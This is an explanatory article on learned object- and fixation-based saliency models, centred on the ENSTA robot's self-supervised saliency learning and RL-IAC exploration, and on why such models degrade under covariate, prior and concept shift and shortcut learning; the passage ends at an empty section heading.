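# Why saliency models learned in one environment fail in another

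## What is a learned saliency model, and what counts as a new context?

A saliency model is a program that takes an image and estimates how much each part of it deserves attention. Its output is a saliency map, an image-sized array of scores. Some researchers count a location as salient if people tend to look at it, others if it belongs to an object that a robot can use. Most current models learn which locations are salient from examples, which might come from a particular office building or from a few dozen volunteers looking at photographs on a screen.

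In *Exploring to learn visual saliency*, Craye, Lesort and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that learned which things in an office are objects. They steered it through the offices, corridors, laboratory and hall of a building at ENSTA ParisTech, a French engineering school, with a colour-and-depth camera one metre above the floor. In fifteen minutes they collected around 4,000 images, typically of chairs, desks and boxes. If somebody carried this robot into a house, its camera would record sofas, rugs and toys on the floor, with light coming from different places. The model would still produce a saliency map for every image, whether or not the scores still made sense.

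An environment-specific saliency model has learned from one setting and specialised to it. Its maps may well still make sense in a new setting. Craye and colleagues tested a model on images from a house after it had learned from videos of tabletops, not from the office. It did better than the general-purpose saliency programs in the comparison, though its maps looked less neat than in the settings it had learned from. In *RL-IAC*, an earlier paper on the same kind of robot, Craye, Filliat and Goudou (2016) describe their maps as dedicated to the environment that the robot explored, but they expect the robot to keep learning when it meets something new.

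### Three things that go by the name of saliency map

People see fine detail only with a small central part of the retina, so they move their eyes to point that part at whatever they want to see. Each pause of the gaze is a fixation, and an eye tracker records where it lands. In fixation-based saliency, a location scores high if people are likely to fixate on it. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) reports 39 observers per image for MIT300, a standard test set of 300 photographs, with each observer looking freely for two seconds. That usually gives four to six fixations per person, or about 200 points on each photograph.

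Object-based saliency marks the pixels that belong to objects of interest. The ENSTA team counts anything that stands on a floor or table and has a diagonal of 10 to 180 centimetres. Under that rule, a red power socket on a white wall scores low and a white cupboard in front of the wall scores high. A map of fixations could easily rank the socket above the cupboard, because the socket stands out more.

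The third use comes from research on explaining neural networks, where a "saliency map" marks the pixels that contributed most to a classifier's output, such as the label "dog". *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (Borji, 2018) explains that these attribution maps are meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on, and are not expected to match human fixations. From here on, "saliency map" means a map of predicted fixations or a map of objects.

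### From contrast rules to learned networks

Saliency models grew out of a theory that the brain's visual system contains a map of how important each place in view is, with importance coming from local contrast in brightness, colour or orientation. Borji traces the computational line from Treisman and Gelade's 1980 work through Koch and Ullman's 1985 architecture to the model that Itti, Koch and Niebur published in 1998. That model first extracts separate maps for intensity, colour and orientation at several scales. It then compares each small region with its surroundings, so a red patch produces a strong response when it is alone on grey and a weak one among other red patches. Finally, it normalises the maps and adds them up.

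The designers chose these rules by hand. An advantage is that a rule nobody fitted to a building cannot have picked up patterns specific to that building, though it can still be a bad rule there. The disadvantage is that people look at many things that have no special contrast, so later researchers added detectors for faces and text, and cues such as where a person in the picture is looking.

According to Borji, progress then stalled between about 2010 and 2014, until deep neural networks and much larger datasets arrived. Eye tracking in a laboratory is slow, so SALICON, a dataset with 10,000 training images, uses crowd workers' mouse movements over a picture in place of eye movements. Many models now learn from SALICON first and then from a smaller set of real fixations. Progress also came from reusing networks trained for other tasks, as when *Deep Gaze I* (2014) took its features from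 a network that had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its successor, *DeepGaze II* (2016), captured 87% of what can be predicted about a person's fixations from where other people look in the same image, compared with 56% for *Deep Gaze I*.

The meaning of the term also changed over these years. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, note that a saliency map used to be a theory of how the brain combines simple features and can now be any map that predicts fixations. The term broadened similarly in robotics, where it can now include a model that a robot learns from its own depth camera.

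### What a robot does with the map

A robot doesn't have the time or computing power to examine every part of every image in detail, so it first makes a quick pass over the whole image to pick out candidate regions. It then zooms in on those regions, drives closer, or runs its object recogniser or grasp planner on them alone. A saliency map is one way to do the quick pass.

How much time this saves depends on the alternative. In *Environment Exploration for Object-Based Visual Saliency Learning*, Craye, Filliat and Goudou (2016) timed a learned saliency model and a geometric method on an ordinary four-core desktop processor. The geometric method, which finds objects by locating the floor and walls in the depth data, processed between 0.5 and 1.5 images per second. The saliency model needed only the colour image and processed eight per second. But the recogniser never receives what the quick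 pass leaves out, so an error in the saliency map can do more harm than the same error in a program that only labels photographs.

### Probabilities and scores

Kümmerer and colleagues define a fixation model as a probability distribution. Given an image I, the model assigns each pixel x a probability p(x | I) that a fixation lands there, and these probabilities add up to one. An object model assigns each pixel a score between 0 ("not salient") and 1 ("salient"), and the scores need not add up to one.

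The difference matters when the scene changes. The corridor of the ENSTA building contained nothing that the robot should count as an object, so the correct object map is close to 0 everywhere. A fixation model still has to predict where people will look, because they look somewhere even in a picture of an empty corridor. Twenty mugs on a table can all score 0.9 in an object map, but a fixation map divides the probability among them.

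### AUC and center bias

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common measure for saliency maps. To compute it, one sets a threshold and keeps only the pixels that score above it. The true positive rate is the share of fixations that fall on the kept pixels, and the false positive rate is the share of unfixated pixels that are kept. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. AUC is also how often the map scores a randomly chosen fixated location above a randomly chosen unfixated one, so guessing yields 0.5. For an object map, object pixels take the place of fixations.

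AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in a map doesn't change it. This is useful when comparing two programs that use different scales. But AUC can miss a failure that matters to a robot that acts on every pixel above 0.5. If all the scores fell below 0.5 in a new building, the robot would ignore every object there, and the AUC could still be excellent.

Another weakness of AUC is that it rewards models for predicting center bias, the tendency of viewers to look near the middle of an image whatever it shows. On MIT300, Bylinskii and colleagues found that a blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every photograph, scored an AUC of 0.78. Another person's fixations on the same photograph scored 0.80. A variant called shuffled AUC removes the blob's advantage by drawing its unfixated locations from places where people looked in other images, since most of those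 places are also near the middle.

### Information gain

Information gain deals with center bias by making it the baseline. It measures how much better a model predicts fixations than the baseline does, in bits per fixation:

IG = (1/N) Σ [log₂ p(xᵢ | Iᵢ) − log₂ p_base(xᵢ | Iᵢ)]

Here N is the number of fixations, xᵢ is the location of fixation i, Iᵢ is the image in which it occurred, and p_base is the probability under the baseline. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) uses this form, with base-2 logarithms and the same center bias for every image.

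Suppose the baseline gives a fixated pixel a probability of 0.0001 and the model gives it 0.0002. The ratio is two, and the base-2 logarithm of two is one, so the model gains one bit on this fixation. A ratio of four would gain two bits, and a ratio of one half would lose one. *Deep Gaze I* interprets the average gain as the number of bits per fixation that someone would save by encoding the fixations with the model instead of the baseline.

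The measure punishes confident mistakes. If a model gains one bit on each of nine fixations, and gives the tenth a probability 1,024 times smaller than the baseline does, it loses ten bits there and its average is −0.1. The scores that Bylinskii and colleagues computed for some simple predictions on MIT300 show the effect on real data:

| Prediction | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain (bits per fixation) |
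|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations of unlimited observers (estimate) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| Fixations of one other observer | 0.80 | 0.64 | −8.49 |
| Blob in the middle | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Fixation map from a different image | 0.68 | 0.50 | −6.90 |
| Same score everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

A map built from one other observer's fixations scores fairly well on AUC but very badly on information gain, because a handful of fixations leaves most of the image with a probability near zero. A map can also score poorly just because it doesn't suit the measure. Kümmerer and colleagues show that no single map does best on every measure, even if the true distribution of fixations is known. They recommend deriving a separate map for each measure from the same probabilities, for example by dividing them by the center bias for shuffled AUC.

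Information gain suits questions about transfer because its differences and ratios are meaningful, so one can state what share of a loss a remedy recovers. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) uses it for this reason, and reports that performance fell by around 40% when a model was moved from one photograph dataset to another. The baseline for each image comes from the fixations on all the other images in the same dataset, so it already includes the local center bias. This makes it a fairly demanding test for a model trained elsewhere. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) also breaks the gain down by image location, which shows where a model falls short.

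### F1

Object models need a measure that accounts for the threshold, and the ENSTA team uses F1. They label every pixel that scores 0.5 or more as salient, then count the object pixels marked correctly (true positives, tp), the pixels marked by mistake (false positives, fp) and the object pixels missed (false negatives, fn). F1 is 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn) and ranges from 0 to 1.

Plain accuracy would mislead here because over 80% of their pixel samples are not salient. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 150 of which belong to objects. A map that marks nothing as salient is 85% accurate but has an F1 of 0. If a map instead finds 120 of the 150 object pixels and wrongly marks 60 others, accuracy rises only to 91%, while F1 rises to 0.73.

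### Three ways for a setting to be new

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a saliency model, the shift can be in which images appear or in the rule that links an image to its saliency.

In a covariate shift, the images change but the rule for scoring their pixels stays the same. The robot in the house sees a chair on a patterned rug, lit by a table lamp. The chair's pixels look different from those in the office, but they should still score 1 because the chair stands on the floor and the robot can push it. A model with good enough features would perform as well in the house as it did in the office.

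A prior shift changes how common salient locations are, or where in the frame they tend to lie. Even within the ENSTA building, the corridor had no salient objects and the hall had many. Mounting the camera lower moves the same objects up in the image. In fixation data, the usual example is a center bias that is stronger in one dataset than in another. Prior shift can also change a score without changing how well the model tells objects from background. The map above finds 80% of object pixels and wrongly marks about 7% of the rest. At the same rates in a tidier room, where only 50 pixels in 1,000 belong to objects, it would find 40 of them and wrongly mark about 67 others. F1 would drop from 0.73 to 0.51, while AUC could stay the same.

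Concept shift is a change in the rule that assigns scores to image content, so the same content should receive a different score. Suppose the owner of the house wants the robot to pick up cups and toys and leave the furniture alone. The chair that rightly scored 1 in the office should now score 0, even if the two images are identical. Fixations shift in this way when the viewer's task changes. People searching a photograph for keys look at different places from people viewing it freely. A model that receives only the image cannot detect this change, so someone has to supply new labels or give it the task as an input.

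## How does a robot learn what is salient in its own surroundings?

The robot at ENSTA learns what is salient without images labelled by people. Its camera records distance as well as colour, and one program uses the distance data to pick out objects by geometry alone, as things of moderate size standing on a floor or table. That program is slow and leaves large parts of each image undecided, so the team used its output as training labels for a second program. The second program learns what the objects look like in colour and then scores the salience of every pixel without the distance data.

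The team built several versions between 2015 and 2018. The last version, which Craye and colleagues published in a robotics journal in 2019, takes its image features from a deep network. It also includes RL-IAC, a method for choosing where the robot should drive next so that it learns quickly.

### Labels from a depth camera

The depth camera, a Kinect, measures a distance for most pixels, and the program turns these distances into a three-dimensional cloud of points. It first finds the largest flat surface, usually the floor or a tabletop, by fitting planes to small random sets of points and keeping the plane that the most points lie on. It treats large planes at right angles to this surface as walls. The program then groups the remaining points into blobs and rejects any that are too small, too large or too far from the floor. It also rejects blobs that touch the edge of the image, because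 a strip of wall there can easily have the dimensions of an object.

Each pixel then gets one of four labels. Pixels in an accepted blob are "salient", and pixels on the floor or a wall are "not salient". Pixels for which the camera returned no usable distance are "unavailable", and the rest are "undetermined". Only the first two labels are used in training. Craye and colleagues found in 2016 that the program is rarely wrong when it labels a pixel "salient" or "not salient", though the 2018 paper shows a frame in which it got the floor wrong and produced bad labels as a result.

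The program tends to miss the same kinds of objects. It finds none more than about four metres away, and it often gets no distance reading from shiny things such as computer screens and plastic bottles. It doesn't label objects cut off by the frame, and it may also miss a low cabinet whose points merge with the floor's.

Other limits come from the definition of an object. A coat on a hook will never be labelled salient, even if the robot's job is to fetch coats. The size limits are also a choice. Craye, Filliat and Goudou (2015) set the upper limit at about 30 centimetres in the earliest version, *Apprentissage incrémental de la saillance visuelle pour des applications robotique*, and say they chose the size criteria to suit the available datasets. The limit was 150 centimetres by 2016 and 180 by 2018. By raising it, the designers caused a concept shift themselves, since an office chair that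 was too big to be salient in 2015 was salient a year later.

The second program can fill many of the gaps because the robot moves. A chair at the far end of the hall has no label now, but it will get one when the robot comes within four metres, and the model can then recognise it from further away. The 2015 paper reports a small experiment on this. The team trained one model on each image and tested it on the same image. They then trained another on half of about forty frames from a video of a table and tested it on the other half. The second model found more of the object pixels, which surprised them. It recovered parts of a cap and a stapler that had failed the geometric criteria in the single frame but passed them from another angle. Its map was also noisier, with more false positives.

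### From labels to a score for every pixel

Craye and colleagues feed the colour image into GoogLeNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, which other researchers had adapted to locate objects as well. They take the output of its last convolutional layer, which consists of 1,024 feature maps. Each map shows roughly where in the image some visual pattern occurs. The maps have a sixteenth of the image's resolution in each direction, so an image of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 30 cells, each described by 1,024 numbers.

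All the learning in the building happens in a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each run through a chain of yes-or-no tests on the 1,024 numbers and end in a score. The team kept the network's weights fixed because they worried that a badly configured round of training could damage what the network had already learned.

Random forests normally learn from a complete dataset in one go. The team found the existing versions for continuous learning too slow or too inaccurate, so they adapted the ordinary kind:

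1. The program picks 500 pixels at random from those that have a usable label in the new frame, and adds them to a store.
2. If the store now holds more than 100,000 samples, the program deletes samples at random until it is back at that limit.
3. It picks 4 of the 50 trees at random and retrains them on 70% of the store.

These sizes determine how fast the model can change. The store is full after 200 frames. From then on, each frame's samples replace an equal number of old ones, and about half of any one frame's samples are gone after another 140 frames. The trees change much faster, with roughly half retrained at least once after eight or nine updates. If the forest's score is the average over its trees, and a new kind of object starts with a score of 0 from all of them, one update can raise the average to 0.08 at most. The object will usually need eight or nine updates to reach 0.5, even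 if every retrained tree gives it a score of 1.

To make a saliency map, the forest scores all 1,200 cells of the grid. The program then divides the original image into 350 superpixels, small patches whose borders tend to follow the edges of objects, and gives each patch the score of the nearest cell. The result looks sharper than the grid, though it contains at most 350 different scores.

This stage doesn't use depth, so the map also covers the distant chair and the shiny screen. It can even cover objects the robot has not yet seen. In one recording, a seat first came into view at frame 400, and a model trained only on earlier frames already scored it as salient. The paper attributes this to the model having learned part of what the background looks like. This is useful in the laboratory but could cause errors elsewhere. If anything that doesn't resemble ENSTA's floors and walls tends to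 score high, a patterned rug might score high too.

### Choosing where to drive

A robot that wanders at random spends much of its time in places where it can learn little. To avoid this, RL-IAC (Reinforcement Learning-Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity) uses an older curiosity algorithm by Oudeyer and colleagues, which directs a learning robot to wherever its errors are currently falling fastest. This keeps the robot away from what it already knows and what it can't learn.

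The program divides the floor plan into squares of five metres, splits a square in two if a wall runs through it, and keeps a separate record of errors for each region. When the robot takes an image, the program computes the F1 of the saliency map against the depth labels and records the error

Err = 1 − F1.

The comparison uses only pixels that the depth program labelled "salient" or "not salient". If the map misses a chair six metres away, or marks a blank computer screen as background, the error the robot calculates doesn't change, because those pixels have no label.

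Next, the program fits a straight line to the last ten or so errors in the region. If β is the slope of that line, the learning progress is

LP = (2/π) |atan(−β)|.

Suppose the error in the office falls from 0.60 to 0.42 over ten observations, or by 0.02 each time. Then β is −0.02, the arctangent of 0.02 is almost exactly 0.02, and multiplying by 2/π (about 0.64) gives an LP of about 0.013. The formula can in theory return values up to 1, but errors lie between 0 and 1, so the slopes are always shallow and LP is in practice the steepness of the line times 0.64. Even a fall from 1 to 0 over ten steps gives an LP of only 0.06.

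Because the rule takes the absolute value of the arctangent, a region where the error rises by 0.02 per observation also gets a value of 0.013. The 2016 versions used −β alone, which made such a region unattractive. The newer rule makes more sense for a robot in a changing building. If somebody refurnishes the office, the error there rises, and once the robot has measured this on a visit, the rule favors further visits. The drawback is that random fluctuations in the error also produce a slope, which the rule counts as progress.

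Driving to the region with the highest LP could still waste time, because that region may be at the other end of the building. RL-IAC therefore plans ahead on a navigation graph, in which each region is a node with links to at most four neighbours. Before every real move, the program simulates 1,000 trips of up to one kilometre from the robot's current region. It learns from them how much each move is worth, using a standard method called Q-learning:

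Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the value of making move a from region s, and r is the learning progress in s′, the region where the robot arrives. The last term is the value of the best move from s′, discounted by γ = 0.9.

Suppose the office is one move to the left with an LP of 0.013, and the hall is two moves to the right with an LP of 0.020, past a stretch of corridor where the robot has nothing to learn. Counting only the first arrival, with γ at 0.9, the office is worth 0.013 and the hall 0.9 × 0.020 = 0.018, so the robot sets off for the hall. In the first version of RL-IAC, Craye and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which would make the hall worth only 0.002, and the robot would choose the office. The robot also makes one move in ten at random, and any region with fewer than three observations gets a very high artificial LP so that the robot looks at it early.

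All the regions share a single forest, so what it learns in the laboratory can change its error in the office, while the recorded error for the office stays as it was on the last visit. *On the Use of Intrinsic Motivation for Visual Saliency Learning* (2016) adds a "backward evaluation" to deal with this problem. The team's first attempt, *Exploration Strategies for Incremental Learning of Object-Based Visual Saliency* (2015), used uncertainty and novelty instead of progress to choose what to observe.

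These experiments simulated the robot's driving, using images the team had recorded while steering it. When RL-IAC chose a region, the program supplied a random image taken there and advanced a clock by the time the drive would have taken. A full run of 3,000 moves took about eight hours of simulated time. The team repeated each strategy ten times, which would have been hard with a real robot.

RL-IAC reduced the error fastest in the ENSTA building and in two artificial buildings assembled from public videos, although a fixed tour of all the regions did about as well in the one with a short corridor. When the robot drove randomly in the ENSTA building, it spent 40% to 50% of its time in the corridor, where there were no objects. RL-IAC cut this to between 20% and 30% for most of the run. With RL-IAC, the robot spent almost 20% of its time in the office at first and none later, when the model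 had stopped improving there. RL-IAC saves time but doesn't produce a better map in the end. Given enough images, the error levelled off at roughly that of a model trained on the whole recording at once.

### Tests in familiar rooms

For the main comparison, Craye and colleagues used the ENSTA recording and RGB-D Scenes, a public set of eight videos of everyday objects on tables in kitchens, offices and meeting rooms. They held randomly chosen frames out of the training data, marked the objects by hand, and drew ROC curves, which plot true positives against false positives and are summarised by AUC.

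The team compared their system with SALGAN, a network that predicts fixations; DSS, which outlines salient objects in photographs; and CAM, the same object-locating network that supplies the 1,024 feature maps. They also compared it with an older version that uses "Make3D" features, a set of 39 numbers describing the colour of each pixel and its surroundings at several scales.

The learned model with deep features came first on both collections, with the Make3D version close behind. This was expected, since the model had learned in the same environment from labels very similar to the test labels. The people who marked the test images had followed the same rule as the depth program, whereas SALGAN and DSS had learned other rules. DSS, for example, tends to highlight only the one or two most striking objects in a scene, which hurts its performance a lot in a cluttered office.

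The ENSTA test was also easy because the robot recorded five images per second while moving at half a metre per second, so successive images were about ten centimetres apart. When a random frame from such a video is held out for testing, nearly identical frames remain in the training data.

In a stricter test from its first 2016 paper, the team filmed a room for five minutes, moved the chairs, desks and bins, and filmed it again. The version of the model with the 39 simple features learned from the first video and still beat three general-purpose saliency programs on the second, so even this version could handle rearranged furniture in the room it was trained in.

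### One test in a house

The only real test of transfer in the 2018 paper uses 80 frames that Ciptadi, Hermans and Rehg had recorded with a mobile robot in a house. The frames came with pixel-by-pixel annotations, whereas the ENSTA team had made the annotations for its other tests itself. The model had learned from all of RGB-D Scenes and had no training in the house.

The version with deep features came first again. The Make3D version did very poorly. At home the two had been almost level, with the same depth labels and the same kind of forest, so the difference in the house most likely comes from the features. This means that a test in familiar rooms can't tell you which of two models will travel well. Simple colour features were enough to separate the objects from the background in rooms the model knew, but whatever the forest had learned from them was of little use in the house. GoogLeNet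 had learned its features from a huge variety of photographs, and they held up much better. (Why a model picks up such habits from its training setting is the subject of the next section.)

The features can't be the whole explanation, though. CAM uses the same network and did worse than the learned model, even after the team switched off all the object classes that didn't occur in the images. So the forest had apparently learned something on the tabletops that was still useful in the house.

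The test probably also involved some concept shift. In 2015 the team used only 15 images from this collection, after removing those that didn't fit their definition of a salient object. In 2018 they used a broader definition and all 80 frames with the original annotations, which Ciptadi and colleagues had not made with the ENSTA rule in mind. The model still came first, which counts in its favour.

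This experiment can't show how much accuracy the model lost in the move from the tabletops to the house. Measuring that would take a second model trained in the house and tested on the same frames, and there wasn't one. Comparing the curves for the two settings doesn't help either, because both the images and the annotators changed. The maps from the house were less neat, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar environment, and this suggests that some accuracy was lost.

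The sample is also small, with 80 frames from a single house. The model tested there was trained on eight videos from several rooms, which offer more variety than one office building, and the model trained at ENSTA was not tested in the house. Finally, the general-purpose programs that it outperformed date from 2017 or earlier. The result shows that a model trained on site can still work elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with current saliency models.

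### The case for specialising

Deep features transfer well between environments, but a robot may still benefit from learning on site. The paper's argument is that a household robot works indoors, with a limited number of objects and for particular tasks, so it has little use for a detector that handles every kind of scene. Such detectors took hours or days to train on powerful hardware, with thousands to millions of images, and were hard to update when something new turned up. A robot that learns on site can become good at detecting what is salient in its own building in a few hours, and can keep learning if the building changes.

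On this view, specialisation is harmless as long as the model keeps learning. A model trained once on the building and then frozen is just as specialised, but it cannot adapt if its surroundings change. In the experiments, the continuously learning model and the frozen one ended with about the same error, and the paper identifies flexibility as the main difference between them.

That is plausible, but the 2018 experiments don't measure it. Both models learned from the same recordings of rooms in which nothing changed, so flexibility had no chance to help. The team's *BioVision* (2019) examines how curiosity-driven exploration adapts to a changing environment, using a platform that combines cameras with wide and narrow fields of view.

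Two of the system's advantages, speed and flexibility, also conflict. To get the full benefit of the fast colour model, the robot has to stop running the depth program when it has finished exploring, as the first 2016 paper proposes. But the depth program supplies all the labels, so without it the colour model stops learning and the system loses its flexibility. A robot could switch the depth program back on from time to time, but it would need some way to tell when.

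### How an object can drop out unnoticed

A saliency map scores pixels, while an object recogniser needs a box around each object. The system gets candidate boxes from two places. The depth program supplies a box for each of its blobs, typically between none and seven per image, and includes blobs that it labelled "undetermined". A separate algorithm, EdgeBoxes, proposes 100 more from the edges in the colour image and gives each of them an edge score. The saliency map then decides which boxes survive. For a box B that is w pixels wide and h pixels high, the score is

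SC(B) = (1 / (w × h)) Σ S(i, j),

where S(i, j) is the saliency of a pixel and the sum runs over all the pixels in the box. In other words, it is the mean saliency inside the box. The program discards a depth box if this mean is below 0.2. For the other boxes it multiplies the mean by the edge score and discards the box if the product is below 0.01. The authors chose both cut-offs because they gave a good balance between false alarms and misses on their own data.

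This worked well in the environment where the map was learned. Ranking the EdgeBoxes proposals by the learned map put more real objects near the top on both collections, while ranking them by a general-purpose saliency map brought no significant improvement. The team didn't test the boxes or the cut-offs on the images from the house.

For example, a toy chest might fill half of its box. In the building where the model learned, the chest's pixels score 0.7 and the background scores 0, so the mean is 0.35 and the program keeps the box. In a new house, where the wood is darker and the light is warmer, the same kind of chest scores only 0.3 per pixel. The mean drops to 0.15 and the program discards the box, so the recogniser never examines the chest.

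Detecting the mistake depends on the depth program. If the chest touches the edge of the image, the depth program still finds the blob and draws a box around it, but its pixels are "undetermined". The error calculation leaves those pixels out, so the robot's error for that frame could be zero. If the depth program is off, the robot can't compute an error because it has no labels to compare with. EdgeBoxes may still propose the chest, but with an edge score of 0.05, the product falls from 0.0175 to 0.0075, which is below the cut-off.

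The ROC curves from the house can't rule this out because they depend only on the order of the scores, so a model could rank first on them and still miss the chest.

The robot would detect that its saliency map had missed the chest if the chest stood well inside the frame and less than four metres away, with the depth program running and the model still learning. The depth program would label the chest's pixels "salient", so the map's low scores there would count as false negatives and raise the error. The same frame would also supply training samples from the chest, so the forest could start to correct itself within a few updates.

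## Why does a model carry the habits of its training setting with it?

A saliency model learns a rule that fits its training labels, and usually many rules fit. In the ENSTA building, a model could do well by recognising chairs and boxes. It could do about as well by recognising the building's floor and walls and marking everything else as salient. Testing on more images from the same building wouldn't distinguish the two models. Testing in a house probably would, because the first model would still recognise chairs, while the second would also mark the rugs on the floor.

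Even a model that recognises objects correctly can fail in the house. Objects may be much rarer there, or the owner may want the robot to look for different things. The labels from the first building may also omit objects common in houses. These problems often occur together, but they cause different errors in the saliency map, and more data or better features help with only some of them.

### Cues that work only at home

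*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the shape. It had learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in those images showed that the designers wanted the network to use shape.

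Most pictures of cows contain grass, so a network that detects grass instead of cows will label most of these pictures correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also mention a network that labelled a green hillside without any animals "herd of grazing sheep". Such networks generalise to new images, but they rely on the wrong feature.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps to reduce the error and tends to favour simple rules. Once a simple rule predicts the labels, learning anything else does little to reduce the usual error measure. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) calls this tendency "simplicity bias" and lists colour, texture and background among the features that networks learn in place of harder evidence about the object. The ENSTA forest is trained without gradient descent, but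 this training doesn't favour cues that work in other environments either, because the algorithm chooses each test in a tree for how well it separates the training labels.

The forest probably relied on such a local cue when it marked the seat that the robot hadn't yet seen. But it didn't mark everything unfamiliar, since in the examples Craye and colleagues show, it left out trees outside a window, which were almost certainly too far away for the depth program to have labelled.

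Fixation models can take shortcuts too. Kümmerer and colleagues trained a single model on five photograph datasets with no dataset-specific settings. It did worse on each dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone, but the drop was smaller than when models were tested on datasets they had never seen. The team suspects that the network detects which dataset an image belongs to and adjusts its prediction. For example, it might infer the dataset's center bias from artifacts its feature extractors produce at the image border. This shortcut would fail on images from other datasets.

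Geirhos and colleagues describe a very similar case in medicine, where a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. A saliency model could likewise learn to recognise the walls of ENSTA's corridor and give everything in the image a low score. This would always be right at ENSTA, because the corridor had no objects in it. In a house, the robot would miss a box of toys in the hallway.

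### Do larger models still take shortcuts?

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that bigger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because they still contain systematic patterns such as cows on grass. Recent work on vision-language models, which process images and text together, mostly supports this claim. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is a benchmark that tests models with questions about images in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. It covers 124 such patterns, and even the best of the 15 large models tested often relied on them. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) cites further evidence of background bias in large models and concludes that scale alone isn't enough to fix it.

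In the 2025 benchmark, further training on synthetic examples helped the models with misleading patterns that those examples didn't contain, so they can learn to rely less on shortcuts in general. But their overall performance dropped. That isn't too surprising, since context is often informative. For example, a blurred shape on a desk is more likely to be a mug than a shoe.

Removing the background wouldn't solve everything, because *Metonymy in vision models* finds that information also leaks between parts of the same object. For example, the score for a chair's seat might depend on whether its legs are visible, and a tablecloth in the new house could hide them.

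All this evidence comes from classifiers and question-answering models, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a saliency model's drop in performance comes from shortcuts. There is little evidence from robotics, and *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that shortcut learning has received only limited attention there. The paper's remedy is to mask the regions that aren't salient so that the robot's main model can't use them. This would work less well if the mask came from a learned saliency map that had its own shortcuts.

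A robot that keeps learning may still learn shortcuts. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation* cites research on "model myopia", in which models that learn continuously come to rely on locally convenient features. If this applies to the ENSTA forest, a few hours in the house might repair its map only by replacing one set of local cues with another, and the robot would have the same problem in the next building.

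### When salient things are rarer

A cue can lose much of its value even if it stays just as good at telling objects from background. Suppose that 20% of the pixels in the first building are salient, and that some cue, such as a grey plastic texture, appears on 80% of salient pixels and 5% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pixel with the cue is salient:

P(salient | cue) = (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.80.

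The robot then moves to a tidy house, where only 5% of the pixels are salient. If nothing else changes, the probability falls to 0.46. If the cue also turns up on 20% of the background, perhaps because the kitchen has grey plastic panels, it falls to 0.17. For 10,000 pixels, the numbers are:

| Setting | Salient pixels with the cue | Other pixels with the cue | Correct probability | Frozen model's score |
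|---|---|---|---|---|
| First building | 1,600 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| House with fewer objects | 400 | 475 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Same house, cue also common in the background | 400 | 1,900 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The frozen model outputs 0.80 in all three cases because it learned that number in the first building and has no labels from the house to correct it. In the last case, a robot that acts on every score above 0.5 would inspect all 2,300 pixels with the cue, and 1,900 of them would be background.

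The two changes in the house need different corrections. In the first building, the cue is 16 times as common on salient pixels as on others (80% against 5%). That ratio stays the same if the only change is that objects become rarer, so the model's scores can be corrected with Bayes' rule if the new share of salient pixels is known. The problem doesn't show up in AUC, which is about 0.88 in both buildings if the model ranks pixels by this cue alone.

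When the cue spreads to the background, the ratio falls from 16 to 4 and AUC drops to 0.80. Correcting for rarity alone would still leave the score at 0.46, far above the true 0.17. Fixing this requires either new labels or another cue that separates plastic panels from plastic objects. The definition of an object hasn't changed, so this is a covariate shift. But a model that has only this cue can't distinguish it from a change in the rule, because the same input should now get a different score.

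### When salient things lie elsewhere in the frame

A model that can use location may learn that objects tend to lie in a certain band of the frame. That band depends on the camera's height and tilt, so the habit can mislead a robot whose camera is mounted at a different height or angle.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, couldn't have taken the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons task. But the networks behind current saliency models may be able to take such a shortcut. If Kümmerer and colleagues are right about the border artifacts, the features can reveal a pixel's position in the frame even though the designers never supplied its coordinates.

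A fixation model should predict center bias, so relying on location isn't always a shortcut. It becomes a problem when the model carries the old setting's bias into a new setting.

### When the robot has a different job

A saliency model trained for a robot that straightens up meeting rooms learns to mark office chairs. It will keep marking them when used on a robot that collects mugs, for which chairs are clutter, and better features will only make it mark them more reliably.

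For fixations, Borji lists a dataset by Koehler and colleagues that covers this kind of change, with 800 indoor and outdoor scenes and four tasks. 100 people explicitly judged what was salient, 22 viewed the images freely, 20 searched for salient things and 38 searched for an object they had been told to find.

Continuous learning doesn't help here if the labels still come from the old rule. In the house, the ENSTA depth program would keep labelling chairs "salient", and the forest would keep learning to mark them. The robot's measured error could fall almost to zero while it kept inspecting furniture. In their 2016 paper, Craye and colleagues suggest replacing the depth program with detectors for particular objects. The forest could then learn the new definition of salience the same way it learned the old one.

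### When the labels cover only part of the scene

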